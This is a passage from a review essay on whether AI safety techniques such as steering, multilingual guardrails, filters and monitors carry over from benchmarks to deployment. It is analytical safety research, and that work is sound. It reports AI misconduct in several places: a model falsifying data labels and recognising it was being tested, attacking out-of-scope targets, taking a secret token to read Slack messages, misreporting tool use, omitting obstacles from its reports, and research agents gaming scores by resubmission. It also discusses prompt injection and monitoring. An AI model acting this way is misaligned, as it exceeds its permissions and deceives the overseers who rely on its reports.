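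Fixing the layer of the intervention adds to the problem. In SteerScope, methods that intervene at a single layer use layer 20 in both models, to match earlier work on HyperSteer, FLAS and a variant of PSR. Layer 20 is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model's 26 layers and about halfway through the larger model's 42. Davarmanesh and colleagues found that the best layers depended on the model. Concept information was concentrated in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the early layers of the 70-billion-parameter Llama and the late layers of the larger Qwen models they examined. Some methods might do better at another layer, and those already developed for layer 20 could have an advantage.

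Model size could change the result in either direction. Larger models usually follow instructions better, which should help prompting, but they may also represent concepts more distinctly, which could reduce the side effects of steering. Prompting also did better in one small test outside the Gemma family. *Mind the coherence gap*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compared prompts with an automatic steering tool from the company Goodfire on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It used ten steering goals with 30 prompts each. Prompting produced strong effects without making the answers less coherent, while steering alone lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and changed the target behaviour less. Combining the two worked better than steering alone. The test covers only one steering tool and a few hundred prompts, so it doesn't show whether A-PSR or an RFM would also lose to prompting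 on those models.

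## How techniques fare in settings they were not built for

In several comparisons in the previous section, researchers tuned steering methods on the same models and kinds of prompt they used for scoring. A developer who uses a technique will also encounter prompts, languages and models that nobody tuned it for. Researchers can simulate this by keeping the technique fixed and changing the setting.

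### One strength for every test

In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose each steering method's strength once, using calibration data separate from the test data, and then kept it fixed. Every test question had two possible answers, one of which showed the target behaviour. The main score is the average probability the model gives that answer, so a model that guesses scores about 0.5.

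A method then has to meet three requirements, called gates. The table shows the results of using two methods, CAA and ITI, to steer four older models of 7 to 13 billion parameters towards refusal. CAA uses the difference in means as its steering direction, and ITI takes its direction from a linear classifier.

| Gate | Requirement | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Probability of the target answer at least 0.70 and at least 0.15 above the unsteered model, accuracy up by at least 0.05, and stable results across questions | 0 of 8 |
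| General ability | Average accuracy on general tests falls by no more than 0.02 | 4 of 8 |
| Robustness | At least 80% of the probability remains under the worst stress | 1 of 8 |

Steering raised both the probability and the accuracy in all eight combinations, so counting wins would give a perfect score even though none passed the control gate. In six combinations, the probability rose by only 0.03 to 0.12, which was too little to pass. In the other two, both on Gemma-7B, it rose by 0.16 and 0.22 but still ended below 0.70. CAA passed the ability gate on every model, and ITI passed it on none.

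The stresses changed how a question was presented but not its content. Some added an instruction to play a role or take a stance. Others relabelled the answers from A and B to 1 and 2, translated the question into Chinese, or encoded it in Base64, which rewrites text as letters, digits and symbols. Ding and colleagues also tried finding the direction with only 5% to 15% of the original data.

Base64 was the worst stress in all eight combinations. Every combination kept more than 90% of its probability with the role instruction or the relabelled answers, but Base64 brought all of them to between 0.46 and 0.51. The models may have failed to decode the questions and guessed, in which case this stress tested their ability to read Base64 more than it tested the steering. The one pass, CAA on Gemma-7B, is less impressive than it sounds, because this kind of ratio favours methods that had little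 effect to lose. Its probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which is 83% of the original, while CAA on Llama-2-7B fell from 0.77 to 0.51, which is 66%, and failed.

### Why retuning inflates a record of wins

If researchers choose a technique's strength separately for each setting, they can report a benefit that no single version of the technique provides. In this invented example, each cell shows by how many percentage points steering lowers the rate of harmful answers.

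| | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10 | 4 | −3 |
| Hindi | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| Role-play | −4 | 2 | 8 |

Retuning the technique for each setting gives reductions of 10, 9 and 8 points, an average of 9. But the strong version on its own averages only 4.7 points and does harm in English, while the medium version helps in all three settings but averages 4. Using more prompts would not remove the inflation that comes from retuning, though it would reduce the lucky scores that come from trying many versions.

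Retuning a technique for a new setting is fair when the people who use the technique could do the same. A company can choose the technique's strength for its own model and product, but it can't choose a new strength for each request without knowing what kind of request it is.

Testing steering at a fixed layer and strength can also make it look worse than it is. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that a useful direction often exists but takes a lot of searching to find, because the best layer and strength differ between concepts. If a test uses one layer for every concept, a failure could mean either that the concept needs a different layer or that no single direction can steer it. Ding and colleagues used the same layer and strength for all eight behaviours they tested on a given model, which may explain some of the failures at the control gate.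 A fairer test would tune the method separately for each concept and model, then keep those settings fixed for every prompt, language and attack.

### Guardrails in other languages

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and much of that training uses English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families on 315 prompts, each in ten languages. They varied the sampling settings to get 61 configurations and collected ten answers per prompt in each language from every configuration, or about 1.9 million responses.

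To analyse them, the researchers used item response theory, which exam designers use to separate a student's ability from a question's difficulty:

probability of a safe answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

ability = θ + δ

difficulty = β + γ + g

Here θ is the model's general safety, and δ adjusts it for the prompt's language. β is the prompt's difficulty in English, γ is the difficulty the language adds to every prompt, and g is the further difficulty it adds to this one. The factor a sets how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, δ, γ and g are zero.

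If a = 1, θ = 2 and β = 0.5, the model answers safely 82% of the time in English. A γ of 0.2 for Swahili would lower that to 79%, and adding a g of 1 for this prompt would lower it to 57%. Most of the drop would then come from the prompt rather than from Swahili.

In the real data, prompt-specific gaps mattered a good deal. The researchers measured predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen safe answer gets a higher predicted probability of safety than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing gives 0.5. Predictions from the language alone scored 0.531, the model without g scored 0.888, and the full model scored 0.940. An average for each language therefore misses much of what determines a failure, though these figures don't show what share of the gap g accounts for. Among prompts not used to fix the scale, the specific gap was larger than the language's overall effect for 44% in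 Javanese, 34% in Swahili, and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages.

English had the highest failure rate of any language in 22 of the 61 configurations, including all 16 of Grok's. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will be safest in English, although the 22 configurations came from only three families.

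Some of the gaps come from faulty tests, such as a translation that turned "hot-wire a car" into "warm a car". But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in g overall. The list of worst prompts also depends on the reference language. The lists of the 100 largest gaps for two different reference languages share about 55 entries on average.

The full model still predicted well for a language left out of the fitting (AUC 0.875). When a model family was left out instead, a simple table of how often each prompt had failed in each language predicted better than the full model (0.863 against 0.834). For a new family, the best guide may therefore be which prompts broke earlier models in the same language.

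Moving a model from conversation to action can affect how well a technique works as much as changing the language does. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) gave 30 models tools for tasks such as filtering job candidates, then asked them to do clearly unethical things in five languages. Adding ethical instructions to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) lowered the overall rate of harmful actions from 13.64% to 2.76%. Even with those instructions, Llama-3.1-8B acted harmfully on 1.23% of the English requests and 40.22% of the Hindi ones. Of the 30 models, 14 did worse in Hindi than in English, four did better and 12 tied.

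The instructions also changed which languages were weakest. Models did reliably worse in Hindi and Portuguese than in English with the instructions, and in Hindi and Spanish without them. A language model made the translations from Portuguese without systematic human review, so translation errors may account for some of these differences. In 8.57% of the cases with a substantive tool call, the model refused or objected in words while making a harmful call. A test that scored only the text could have counted those cases as safe.

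### Methods found by automated researchers

Techniques sometimes carry over well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, devise training methods for ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks. The agents worked on open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. The agents could see the scores but not the test questions.

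Each problem had three to five benchmarks. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark. This favored methods that worked on every benchmark. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, while one that closed 40% on all three would score 40%. An attempt failed if it clearly reduced performance in general knowledge, mathematics or instruction-following.

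For each problem, the researchers held back another benchmark, which the agents never saw or heard about. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on that benchmark for all ten problems. The researchers then applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains remained. They also ran Petri, a tool in which an AI auditor holds conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The methods outperformed no treatment for almost every problem and length of conversation. Petri is the cleanest of these tests, because the researchers had used the held-back benchmark to choose which of the leading methods to test with Petri.

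When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. Using varied settings during development therefore helped it generalise, which adding more wins afterwards would not have done. The researchers trained each model again, so only the recipe carried over to the larger models. All these results compare a trained model with an untrained one, so they don't support a claim that the technique is adequate for any particular use.

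The comparison with people is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with AI safety experience, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%. But the humans submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the 85% figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

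A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck. One such attempt reached the top three for its problem, though none became a reported method. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could produce catastrophically misleading arguments for safety even if no AI system sabotages the work. A hidden benchmark gives some protection, but only when the failures can be measured, as they could be here.

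### Predicting where steering will work

Braun's *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) looks for warning signs in the data used to find a steering direction, which a developer could use to predict where steering will fail. It tests difference in means on 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality.

One sign is whether the examples give similar directions. Each training pair gives a difference between two activations, and the method averages these differences. Braun measured agreement by the cosine similarity between each difference and the average, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) average to (1, 0), and each has a similarity of about 0.995 to that average. The differences (1, 2) and (1, −2) have the same average, but each has a similarity of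 only about 0.45 to it.

The other sign is how well the direction separates examples that show the behaviour from examples that don't:

separation = distance between the two averages / typical spread within a group

If the averages are 2 units apart and the spread is 0.5, the separation is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the spread is 2, the separation is 1 and the groups overlap heavily. Both signs predicted a larger average effect and fewer questions on which steering pushed the model the wrong way. But Braun tested only one layer of one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the results don't show whether steering at a different layer would have worked on the difficult behaviours.

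Robertson and colleagues instead searched across layers, allowing 50 trials for each concept. They found that steering worked well at layers where the examples agreed just before the model began its answer. Across three model families, searching only the 15 layers with the most agreement cut the trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by an average of 39.8%. They also measured granularity, or how much a concept's direction changes from one question to another. Its correlation with the best result found was −0.46, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation in that result between concepts.

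*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) reports much higher accuracy on simpler tasks. The method applies a model's final output step to the activations in an earlier layer and checks whether the correct next word ranks first. A layer's score is the share of prompts that pass this check. Billa compared each concept's highest score with the largest effect of steering, for 24 concepts on five models with up to about 8 billion parameters. The rank correlations were between 0.86 and 0.91.

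Based on these results, Billa advises against using difference in means when the highest score is below 0.05 and expects it to be viable above 0.1. The concept of a continent scored 0.70, and steering raised the target word's probability by 0.77 on Llama-8B. Gender is one exception to the rule. It scored 0.50, but steering added only about 0.01. Billa attributes this to the target word already having a probability of about 0.4, but that would still leave plenty of room for it to rise.

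Part of the high correlation comes from concepts with scores near zero, which hardly respond to steering. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models, though it stayed at 0.84 or more on the other three. Billa also designed the 24 concepts to be alike, with two possible answers, balanced groups and consistent prompts. On tasks that differed in these respects, the correlation was 0.18 and could easily have been chance. Honesty and caution aren't expressed in a single next word, so the rule needs a separate test before anyone applies it to them.

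The study also adds to the evidence that being able to detect a concept in a model does not guarantee being able to steer it. A trained classifier recognised the concept with over 93% accuracy in every layer, but steering in the early layers had no effect.

### From a predictor to a condition of use

A predictor lets a developer replace "this usually works" with "this works where the score is high enough". In the earlier ten-setting example, the average benefit was 9 percentage points and its standard deviation between settings was 4.8. If a predictor has a correlation of r with the benefit, the standard deviation that remains is

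4.8 × √(1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.46, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 4.3 points, which is little better than having no predictor. With a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 2.1 points. If a product needs a reduction of at least 5 points and the predicted benefit is 9, the chance of falling short is about 20% without a predictor, 17% with the weaker one and 3% with the stronger one. These figures assume a normal distribution and ignore uncertainty in the estimates. The developer can also use a predictor to turn down settings where the predicted benefit is low, which can't be identified from an overall average.

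This works only if the predictor passes a test on settings that were not used to choose it. With ten settings and dozens of possible features, some feature will fit the past results by luck. Billa set the thresholds on three models and checked them on two others, which is a reasonable test for new models but a weaker one for new concepts, because the concepts were the same.

The developer also has to be able to check and enforce the condition. A developer can enforce "Use this filter only for typed text" if the product accepts no images, but "Use this filter only for requests in English" offers little protection if an attacker can write in Hindi.

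### Choosing by the most similar benchmark

Another approach is to find the tested setting most like one's own and use whatever won there. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) tried this on methods that stop image and text classifiers from learning misleading shortcuts. For example, if most waterbirds in the training images are on water, a classifier may learn to recognise the water. In earlier published results, the best method on one popular benchmark was the second worst on another.

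The researchers first discarded benchmarks that failed basic checks, such as whether ordinary training produced the problem at all. They measured similarity with a statistic called K:

K = log(likelihood with a correction for the shortcut / likelihood with ordinary training)

Both likelihoods are for the group the classifier handles worst, such as waterbirds on land. A high K means the shortcut causes much of the difficulty. For each test dataset, the researchers took the winning method from the valid benchmark with the nearest K and compared it with the methods that had the best averages. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

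| Test dataset | Best average, all benchmarks | Best average, valid benchmarks | Winner on nearest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22 | 85.37 | 87.41 |
| CheXpert | 71.82 | 74.21 | 73.95 |
| Citybirds | 89.46 | 88.16 | 88.52 |
| CMNIST | 70.83 | 70.99 | 71.09 |
| Metashift | 75.90 | 80.00 | 72.31 |
| NICO++ | 33.33 | 35.56 | 35.56 |
| Waterbirds | 84.79 | 85.57 | 86.68 |
| Dollar Street | 58.65 | 58.81 | 59.25 |
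| Mean | 71.50 | 72.33 | 71.85 |

Choosing a method by the nearest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, but one was a tie and the other four leads were only 0.1 to 1.1 points. On Metashift it gave the worst result by a wide margin. Choosing the best method across all valid benchmarks did slightly better on average over the eight datasets. The evidence for removing invalid benchmarks is therefore at least as good as the evidence for choosing the nearest one.

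Metashift also shows how the rule can go wrong. It consists of photographs of cats and dogs and has a K of 0.18, but the nearest valid benchmark was CMNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits with a K of 0.80. The rule relies on the nearest benchmark even when that benchmark is not similar. Citybirds had a much closer match, since the researchers made it by giving Waterbirds new backgrounds and the two have the same K. Even there, choosing a method by its overall average led to a better one than choosing by results on Waterbirds.

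Later evidence is also mixed. Gusev and Zaytsev's selections from dataset descriptions worked in one of two fields but barely in the other, and they were meant to reproduce a full ranking, not to choose a method for one new dataset. Nobody appears to have tested the nearest-benchmark rule on safety techniques for language models.

### One close match against many distant wins

There is still a good argument for giving a close match great weight. In the ten-setting example, about 85% of the variance in the results was real and the rest was noise. Suppose researchers also test the method in one setting that resembles the developer's, and that the true benefits in the two settings have a correlation of r. The best forecast for the developer's setting is then

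9 + r × 0.85 × (result in the similar setting − 9)

If the method increased harmful answers by 1 point in the similar setting and r is 0.9, the forecast falls from 9 points to about 1.3. A thousand more wins in unrelated settings would barely change that forecast, because they would only make the average of 9 more precise.

But if r is only 0.3, the forecast is 6.4 and the distant wins still count for a good deal. The argument depends almost entirely on r, which developers usually have to guess. Obvious resemblances can mislead them. For example, someone who assumed that guardrails weaken in languages with less training data would have been wrong about Grok in Bengali. K is a more careful measure, but computing it requires labelled examples from the new dataset and two trained classifiers, and values from different kinds of classifier can't be compared.

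Developers could estimate r by running several known techniques in both settings and checking whether the same ones do well. But that requires access to the setting where they plan to use the new technique, in which case they could test it there directly.

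## From test results to a decision to deploy

Whether to deploy a technique in a particular product depends on the failure rate that remains, how often each kind of situation comes up in use, how much damage a failure does, and whether someone can choose the worst situation on purpose. A developer would need to consider these factors even with an exact forecast of how much the technique would improve on the baseline.

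### Winning nine settings out of ten

In an invented example, a model gives harmful outputs to 4% of requests in each of ten settings. A new technique lowers the rate to 1% in nine settings but raises it to 10% in the tenth. If users spread their requests evenly over the settings, the overall rate falls from 4% to 1.9%.

Real use is seldom so even. If w is the share of requests in the tenth setting, then

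overall rate = 1% × (1 − w) + 10% × w = 1% + 9% × w

| Share of use in the tenth setting | Rate with the technique | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.9% | 4% |
| 20% | 2.8% | 4% |
| 33% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 4% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 4% |

The technique does more harm than good once the tenth setting makes up more than a third of use. If that setting is Hindi, an assistant sold mainly in India could easily exceed that share, while one sold mainly in Canada probably wouldn't. An adequacy claim can fail at a much smaller share. If the product must keep harmful outputs below 2%, the technique is good enough only while the tenth setting makes up less than a ninth of use.

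Failures may also do more damage in the tenth setting. The technique prevents three failures for every hundred requests in the first nine settings, and adds six for every hundred in the tenth. If a failure in the tenth setting costs c times as much as one elsewhere, the technique reduces total harm only while

3 × (1 − w) > 6 × c × w

or w < 1 / (1 + 2c). With c = 5, the limit is 1/11, or about 9%, so the technique does more harm than good even under equal use.

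An opponent who knows about the tenth setting can use it every time and will succeed with 10% of requests, compared with 4% without the technique. If such opponents send a fraction a of all requests and everyone else spreads theirs evenly across the settings, the overall success rate is 1.9% + 8.1% × a. The technique therefore does harm once these opponents send more than about 26% of requests.

If the product can recognise requests from the tenth setting as they arrive, the developer can switch the technique off for them. If all settings are used equally, the overall rate then drops to 1.3%, and an opponent gets no more than the original 4%. The developer needs the results for each setting to find this option, because the win count and the average don't show where the harm occurs.

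### Choosing a decision rule

The equal-weight mean makes sense when nobody knows how people will use a product and the tested settings look like a fair sample of that use. It is also reasonable in a research paper whose readers have different products in mind. A developer with usage records has little reason to keep equal weights, because they reflect how many settings of each kind the researchers happened to test.

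The exposure-weighted mean, which weights each setting by its share of use, estimates how many failures will happen after deployment. It suits products with ordinary users and harms that add up, such as insults. But it can hide a high failure rate for one group of users. If 5% of requests are in Hindi and Hindi is the tenth setting, the overall rate is only 1.45%, but someone who writes only in Hindi gets harmful outputs 10% of the time.

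The worst-case rule is to judge a technique by its weakest setting. This is right when an opponent can choose the setting, or when a single failure would be a catastrophe. For other uses it can be too pessimistic. Adding settings can worsen the worst result but never improve it, so a technique that researchers have tested thoroughly may look inferior to one they have hardly tested. The worst result can also reflect bad luck. If the true failure rate is 1% in all ten settings and researchers use 500 prompts in each, the worst setting will typically show eight or nine failures, or about 1.7%. Retesting the worst setting with new prompts corrects for this.

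An opponent can also keep trying within one setting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, includes a test that gives automated attackers n attempts. The model passes only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. Another test covers prompt injection, which uses text on a web page or in a file to redirect an AI agent. The share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell about eighteenfold. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have succeeded at least once 98% of the time before the improvement and 19% afterwards. With 1,000 tries, the new figure would be 88%. The real risk may be higher, since defences that did well on fixed tests have failed against opponents who adapt.

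### What a test without failures proves

If a technique fails with probability p on each request, the chance of no failures in n independent requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence after a perfect result. For large n, this rate is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

A technique that never fails in 10,000 trials could still fail up to about 300 times per million requests. For a product with 10 million requests a day, that could mean 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one failure per million would take 3 million trials without a failure.

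The guarantee is often weaker than this. If researchers divide the 10,000 prompts among ten settings, each setting gets 1,000 prompts and its limit is 3,000 failures per million. This is the limit that matters when an opponent can choose the setting. If the prompts consist of 100 originals with 100 versions of each, and all versions of a prompt succeed or fail together, there are only 100 independent trials and the limit is about 30,000 per million. If the grader notices only half of the failures, the limit doubles.

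OpenAI's card contains two results of this kind. The company replayed 54,218 coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and found no misbehaviour at the highest level of severity, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 55 per million. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that false data would cause, it falsified none in 20,000 runs. That is consistent with a rate of up to 150 per million, well below the 1,700 per million seen without the explanation, so the explanation almost certainly helped in that task. But Apollo doesn't regard low rates in its tests as substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because the model often recognised that it was in a test. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures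 doesn't establish reliability across settings.

### From "it works somewhere" to "it will work here"

All these limits assume that the test prompts resemble the requests the model receives once deployed. In *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness*, Cartwright (2011) explains why a good experiment can't establish this by itself. An ideal randomised trial can prove that a treatment caused an outcome in some of its participants, because if the treated and untreated groups are alike in every other relevant way, only the treatment can explain a difference between them. But this result supports only the claim that the treatment works somewhere.

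Repeated success can support a prediction about a new setting only if the trials are numerous and varied, and there is some reason to expect the result to carry over and an account of how far. One good measurement of an electron's charge is enough for all electrons, because physicists have reason to believe that electrons are alike. But many causal effects depend on complicated combinations of circumstances, so even a long list of successes may be weak evidence about the next setting.

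Cartwright thinks the most useful link is knowing that a treatment has a capacity, meaning that it reliably promotes an outcome across a range of circumstances. The Heimlich manoeuvre, in which a rescuer squeezes a choking person's abdomen, works on almost anyone because people share the relevant anatomy. To support such a claim, researchers usually need to understand why the treatment works, and a few trials won't provide that understanding. They also have to check that the new situation has the necessary helping factors, as a magnet needs a metal object to lift, and nothing strong enough to cancel the effect. The rare exception is when the people in the study are a representative sample of those who will receive the treatment.

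Smaller classes raised reading scores in Tennessee but not in California, as Hardie and Cartwright point out in an article for LSE (2012). California expanded its programme quickly across the state, without enough qualified teachers or classrooms. In Bangladesh, where the nutrition programme described earlier failed, mothers often didn't control what their children ate, because husbands did the shopping and mothers-in-law ran the household. Cartwright therefore warns people to be careful about how abstractly they describe a cause. "Teach mothers about nutrition" accurately described the Indian programme, but it may have worked because it taught whoever controlled the food. Similarly, a developer might describe a filter as blocking harmful requests when it actually recognises certain English phrases.

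How well a safety technique works can depend on something as simple as a sentence in the instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation that appeared to have internet access. According to OpenAI, the model attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. A developer who measured only the second rate would underestimate how often the model attacks outside targets when customers write vaguer instructions.

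Causes can also stop working after someone starts to rely on them. Cartwright and Hardie warn in *Evidence-Based Policy* that causal principles "differ from place to place and from time to time", a passage quoted in *Causal inference and random trials* (2013). One reason is that people adapt. Cartwright mentions Chicago School economists, who argued that when governments try to exploit an economic relationship, people change their behaviour and the relationship disappears. Similarly, users who find that a product blocks typed requests may start sending pictures, so that the mix of settings no longer matches the one the developer used to justify the filter.

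Decision-makers often look for evidence from places like their own. The US Department of Education, for example, advised schools to look for successful trials in at least two typical settings, including ones similar to theirs. Cartwright considers this advice vague, hard to follow and usually bad. Researchers run trials because they don't know all the factors that matter, so they can't easily tell which places are similar. The nearest-benchmark rule in the previous section has the same weakness, although it defines similarity by something researchers can measure.

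### Comparing mechanisms

The philosopher Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) offers a partial solution to a problem called the extrapolator's circle. To apply a result from one population to another, researchers need to know that the two are alike in the relevant ways, but if they already knew that much about the second population, they might not need to study the first.

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out each step of the mechanism in the population they can study, then compare it with the target population only at the steps where the two are likely to differ. If any important difference at an early step would also show up at a later one, checking the later step is enough. Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould, which readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. Researchers compared how the liver processes the poison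 in rats, mice and humans. This allowed them to conclude, without giving people cancer, that rats were the better guide to humans.

For a steering method, the steps might be that a request evokes a concept in the model, the concept's activations lie along the expected direction, and adding to that direction changes the answer. A developer could check each step in a new language with a few dozen prompts before running a full test. Steel's advice to check late steps is especially relevant here because Billa found that a concept can be easy to detect in layers where steering fails.

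This approach is only as reliable as researchers' understanding of the mechanism. Biologists had long studied the liver before making the comparison, and researchers understand steering much less well. For most safety techniques, tracing the mechanism can help a developer choose what to test, but it is unlikely to replace testing.

### How well tests predict behaviour in use

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured the behaviour of OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 both before and after release. They took real ChatGPT conversations, kept everything up to the user's last message, and had the unreleased model write the next answer. A language model then graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content and deceiving the user about tools. After release, the researchers applied the same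 graders to real answers from the new model. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

They compared this replay method with Challenging Prompts, the benchmark that OpenAI already used in system cards and release decisions. It consists of real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. When the live rate of some misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases. The benchmark was right in 7, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

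Better scores on difficult prompts therefore did little to predict which failures would become rarer in use. But this finding rests on only thirteen cases, so the benchmark's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 25% to 81%. The study also compares successive models, whereas a single safety technique added to one model might behave more predictably. These data don't show how well benchmark results for separate filters or monitors carry over to deployment.

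Predicting the size of a rate was harder than predicting the direction of a change. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical replay forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. But Williams and colleagues greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool to do sums while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The main cause was that the replay did not fully reproduce the real product, including its tools. Changes in what users asked mattered less. With a perfect reproduction of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

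For 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the replay forecast for GPT-5.4 was better than assuming that the previous model's live rate would not change. But it was not better on average by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It was better in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

The agreement between forecasts and live rates may also look better than it should, because the same graders produced both. If a grader consistently misses some kind of misbehaviour, the forecast and the live rate will both be too low and will still match. The data left out business customers and conversations with attached files. OpenAI also says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it can't replace deliberate attacks when the concern is a rare catastrophe. Outside evaluators can use the method too, but less accurately.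 The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

OpenAI later used a similar replay to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on the 54,218 coding tasks mentioned earlier. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol. In one flagged task, Astra took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, although the user had only wanted help with duplicate notifications. The difference is large enough to support the claim that Astra is better on tasks like these, but it doesn't show that Astra is good enough to deploy. At the same rate, a million tasks would still produce about 630 severe flags.

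Less severe flags fell overall from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but OpenAI reports that flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more frequent. A company with many credentials on its servers might reasonably care more about that category than about the total.

The next release had a similarly mixed record. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models matched or beat GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They did worse on two tests because they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. In a count of wins, these are two losses among many tests, but they could outweigh the other results for someone who supervises an AI agent by reading its reports, because that person relies on the reports to learn about every other kind of failure.

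*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the system card, is more critical. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time while the tasks people give models become harder, and concludes that similar scores mean developers are falling behind. The new models' scores can't settle this, because a fixed test doesn't measure how much harder the tasks have become, but repeated comparisons of forecasts with live rates could show whether developers are falling behind.

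### Deciding before the evidence is complete

Few safety techniques would meet Cartwright's standard before release. But a developer who waits for certainty keeps using the existing baseline, which may be worse. In the nine-of-ten example, a product that gets a million requests a day, none of them in the tenth setting, would produce 30,000 extra harmful outputs each day of delay.

Suppose a developer can't tell whether a product resembles the first nine settings, where the technique lowers the failure rate by 3 points, or the tenth, where it raises the rate by 6. If q is the probability that it resembles the first nine, the expected reduction is

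3q − 6(1 − q)

This is positive when q is above two thirds. Suppose live monitoring would let the developer detect the harm and withdraw the technique after a tenth of the planned period. The potential loss then falls from 6 points to 0.6, and deployment is worthwhile if q is above about 17%. Trying the technique on a small share of users first has a similar effect.

Reversing a decision to deploy helps only if the developer can detect failures quickly and their effects don't last. This is usually true of insulting answers. But if a model gives someone instructions for making a biological weapon, the developer can't take them back and may never learn that they were used.

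The argument for acting early also depends on what would happen otherwise. If a product is already in use, adding a technique that probably helps is often sensible. But if the developer is relying on the technique to justify releasing a dangerous capability for the first time, the alternative is not to release the product, in which case it would cause no harm. The technique then has to be adequate, regardless of how much better it is than other techniques.

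Using several layers of protection also reduces how much developers have to show for any one technique. If a filter misses 1% of harmful requests and a monitor misses 10%, together they miss 0.1%, provided their errors are independent. But if the monitor misses half of the harmful requests that get past the filter, because the same requests are hard for both to detect, the combined rate is 0.5%. Developers therefore need to test the monitor on the harmful requests that the filter misses, because separate results tables for the two don't include this measurement.

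OpenAI combined these approaches for GPT-6 Astra. It treated the model's own training as the main protection against misaligned behaviour and added monitoring as a further layer. It first restricted access inside the company, then made the model more widely available there as a coding agent. Its monitoring system alerted people who could stop a task. This reduces the damage from a mistaken judgement about the model, but only when the monitoring detects the failure in time.

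### What developers have to show

In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, engineers often set out this kind of reasoning in a safety case. British defence guidance describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. The argument is therefore about a particular use, and evidence that a technique works in general is only part of it.

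The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly calls for developers of the most capable models to explain in writing why the remaining risks are acceptable and what safety margin they have allowed. They also have to describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Their safeguards should withstand deliberate attacks, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

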